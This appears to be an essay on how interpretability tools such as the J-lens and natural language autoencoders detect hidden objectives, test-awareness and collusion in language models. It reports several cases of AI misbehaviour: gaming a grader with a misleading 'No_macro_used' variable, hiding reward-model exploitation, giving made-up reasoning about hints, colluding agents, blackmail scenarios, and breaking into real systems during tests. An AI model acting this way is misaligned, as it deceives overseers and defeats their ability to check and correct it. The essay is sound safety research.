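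The signal was already strong after the model had trained only on the documents, before it had practised cheating, so it may reflect information about cheating in those documents as much as any tendency to cheat. It also disappeared on prompts unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tested only ordinary conversation would have missed it.

The other model's developers trained it to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to those that contain it. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens lists even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but the logit lens showed neither word. The words never appeared in a comparison model's J-lens lists.

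This is good evidence that a hidden objective can leave a readable trace on unrelated prompts. But the researchers knew which two words to look for. Most of the words on the list were like "assistant", "chat" and "prompt", and an auditor who didn't know the objective could easily have overlooked "bias" among them.

### A concept is not a plan

A word such as "fake" can appear in the J-lens for many reasons. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, the J-lens list included "fake", "fraud" and "injection", which described somebody else's attempt to deceive the model. In the blackmail test, "leverage" and "threatening" appeared although Sonnet didn't attempt blackmail in any of the 180 normal runs. It may have considered blackmail and rejected it, or simply recognised that the scenario encouraged blackmail.

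In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) measured how often such words appear in honest agents. They ran groups of four agents, all copies of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and privately instructed two in each group to work together against the assigned task. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluding agents had a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among their top ten J-lens words in at least one middle layer. When the same agents had honest instructions instead, 33 of 100 did. The colluders had just read instructions to collude, so some of their words may only reflect those instructions.

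A plan consists of relations between concepts: who is to be deceived, about what, and to what end. The J-lens doesn't show these relations, so researchers have to test them by intervening. Molinari and Bettineschi tested one relation in a card game where one agent secretly signalled to another whether the count was "negative", "neutral" or "hot". When they swapped the J-lens directions for "negative" and "hot" in the receiving agent, it read 30% of negative hands as hot, compared with 2% normally. A somewhat stronger swap raised this to 57%, while swapping random pairs of words had no such effect. This shows that the receiver used these concepts to decode the signal. Reconstructing a whole scheme would require a test like this for every relation, and researchers would first have to guess what the relations are.

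### Turning activations into sentences

Sentences can express relations that a list of words can't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method for producing them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation, inserted into its prompt in place of a token, and writes a short explanation of it.
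2. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation.

Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of:

error = ‖original activation − reconstructed activation‖²

The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. An explanation can score well without being true or even readable. The explanations are readable largely because both copies first learn from texts in which Claude imagines what a language model would be processing as it read a passage. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is evidence against the verbaliser hiding a private code in its wording.

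In one case from an audit of the unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview, the model had instructions not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. An NLA's explanations described this as a trick to mislead whatever system would grade the task, but the model never wrote down any such intention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for unstated test-awareness in Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the explanation for any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, puts the rate at 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding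 benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is in a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed in the expected direction. Pushing activations towards test-awareness raised it on all six evaluations, and pushing the other way lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more like real use lowered it or left it unchanged on all eleven. These checks support using the measure for comparisons, but they don't show that 26% is the true rate. On the blackmail test, the NLA found less awareness than the model had stated in writing. The statements took up a small part of long replies, so a sample of 50 random tokens often missed them, and even the explanations for tokens near the statements didn't mention a test.

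### Explanations that invent details

NLAs sometimes describe things that aren't there. Given a couplet about a carrot, one NLA mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones.

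The researchers could check those claims against the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's motives that way. The verbaliser is a capable language model, and the researchers acknowledge that it could infer things the activation doesn't encode. If an activation encoded only "grader", "macro" and "false", the verbaliser might add the connections between them. The model would then seem to have reasoned further than it did. An NLA also reads one activation at a time, so it doesn't show how one layer's result leads to the next.

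Interventions can test some claims about motives. In one experiment, Opus 4.6's system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. When the user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's explanation of an activation in the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between them to the model's own activation made it give odd numbers more often, and worked better than adding a random vector. So the explanation included something that influenced the choice. The effect is fragile, though, and the original behaviour didn't seem to recur when the researchers used the model's public interface.

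Using a second tool can help, but only to a limited extent. Gurnee and colleagues scored activations from audits of Opus 4.6 by how strongly the J-lens showed "fictional" and "simulation". An activation that the NLA method flagged as test-aware scored higher than one it didn't flag about 85% of the time. This makes it unlikely that most of the test awareness in the NLA's output was fabricated. But both tools use the same activations, so a discussion of fiction could look like suspicion of a test in both.

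NLAs also helped AI agents audit the model with the hidden objective. According to Anthropic, agents that had an NLA but not the model's training data discovered the objective 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Even with an NLA, most audits failed to find a hidden objective that was already known to exist. The results also depended on the layer used to train the NLA. The output of an NLA trained just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while the output of one trained two-thirds of the way up included individual biases but never the objective behind them.

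### A warning without an explanation

A tool might give a useful warning even if it doesn't show what the model is doing. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to use hints in multiple-choice questions without disclosing them. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, but its chain of thought never mentioned a hint and gave made-up reasons instead.

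The researchers then applied CLTs that Google had trained on the original Gemma to the new model. They reasoned that training had added new computation wherever these CLTs could no longer reproduce the new model's activations. The reconstruction errors were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features were also active on every tested prompt in the new model and on none in the original.

A CLT doesn't have to be faithful to be used this way. Even if it represents two of Gemma's steps as one, it can still fit the original model well and the altered model badly. But an auditor needs a trusted earlier version of the model for comparison. If that version already had the problem, the comparison might show no difference.

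The warning was also far from specific. Training had changed the format of the model's answers as well as its use of hints, and the CLTs couldn't tell these changes apart. The part of the signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change. This casts doubt on Singhal and Kumar's conclusion that there is a general mechanism for concealment. The pattern of errors was almost the same for right and wrong hints, with a correlation of 0.971, and they took this as proof. But we would expect a high correlation anyway if most of the change came from the new format.

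In this case, a simple behavioural test gives a clearer warning than the CLTs do. A model that scores 98% with hints and 38% without them is plainly using the hints, whatever its chain of thought contains. The CLTs also showed roughly where the change was, which could help researchers decide where to start looking. Researchers would still need a faithful account of the new computation to find out whether it is harmful.

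### Positive findings and clean results

How much a finding should change an auditor's mind depends on how often the same sign appears in honest models:

odds of scheming after the finding = odds before × (rate in scheming models ÷ rate in honest models)

For a clean result, the rates are how often the sign is missing. The figures from Molinari and Bettineschi show how different the two can be:

| Sign in the J-lens | Colluding agents | Honest agents | Odds multiplied by, if present | Odds multiplied by, if absent |
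|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, concealment or remorse | 86% | 33% | 2.6 | 0.21 |
| Remorse alone | 51% | 3% | 17 | 0.51 |

Finding remorse is strong evidence of collusion in this experiment, but not finding it only halves the odds of collusion. With the broader set of words, a positive result is weaker evidence of collusion, but a negative result is stronger evidence against it. A negative result can therefore be informative if researchers know how often the tool misses what they are looking for.

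Researchers don't know how often detectors miss real scheming, because they can measure the miss rate only on models they have instructed or trained to misbehave. A model that developed a hidden goal by itself might represent it differently. Even within one benchmark, a detector that works on some scenarios can fail on others. Molinari and Bettineschi built a detector that compares what pairs of agents have in common. It did well on the main scenarios but was near chance on a set where agents had different roles and it could observe each of them only once.

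Researchers can also test a positive finding in ways they can't test a clean result. If "leverage" appears in the J-lens, they can remove it, see whether the behaviour changes, and look for the same idea with another tool. If nothing appears, they have nothing to remove. The model may have had no hidden reasoning, or the tool may have missed it by reading the wrong layer or token, lacking a direction for the concept, or merging the step with another.

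Good behaviour in a test is similarly limited evidence. The model made no blackmail attempts in 180 normal runs, but if those runs were independent, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%. This limit also applies only when the model suspects a test. When the researchers weakened that suspicion, the model attempted blackmail in about 7% of runs.

A clean result applies only to what the researchers searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The second clean result is much stronger because the search covered far more transcripts.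 An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so nobody could use one to search for hidden reasoning on that scale.

### How much assurance developers can offer now

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It lists as a limitation that covert capabilities may be stronger, and test-awareness more common, than the company believes. The J-lens and NLA results make underestimated test-awareness a practical concern, because part of the company's case rests on how its models behave in tests.

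Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither.

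Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

The argument that models are safe because their capabilities are limited gets weaker as models improve. Models are also becoming able to do more reasoning without writing it down, so developers will have to rely more on interpretability tools, even though nobody has measured how often these tools miss real scheming.
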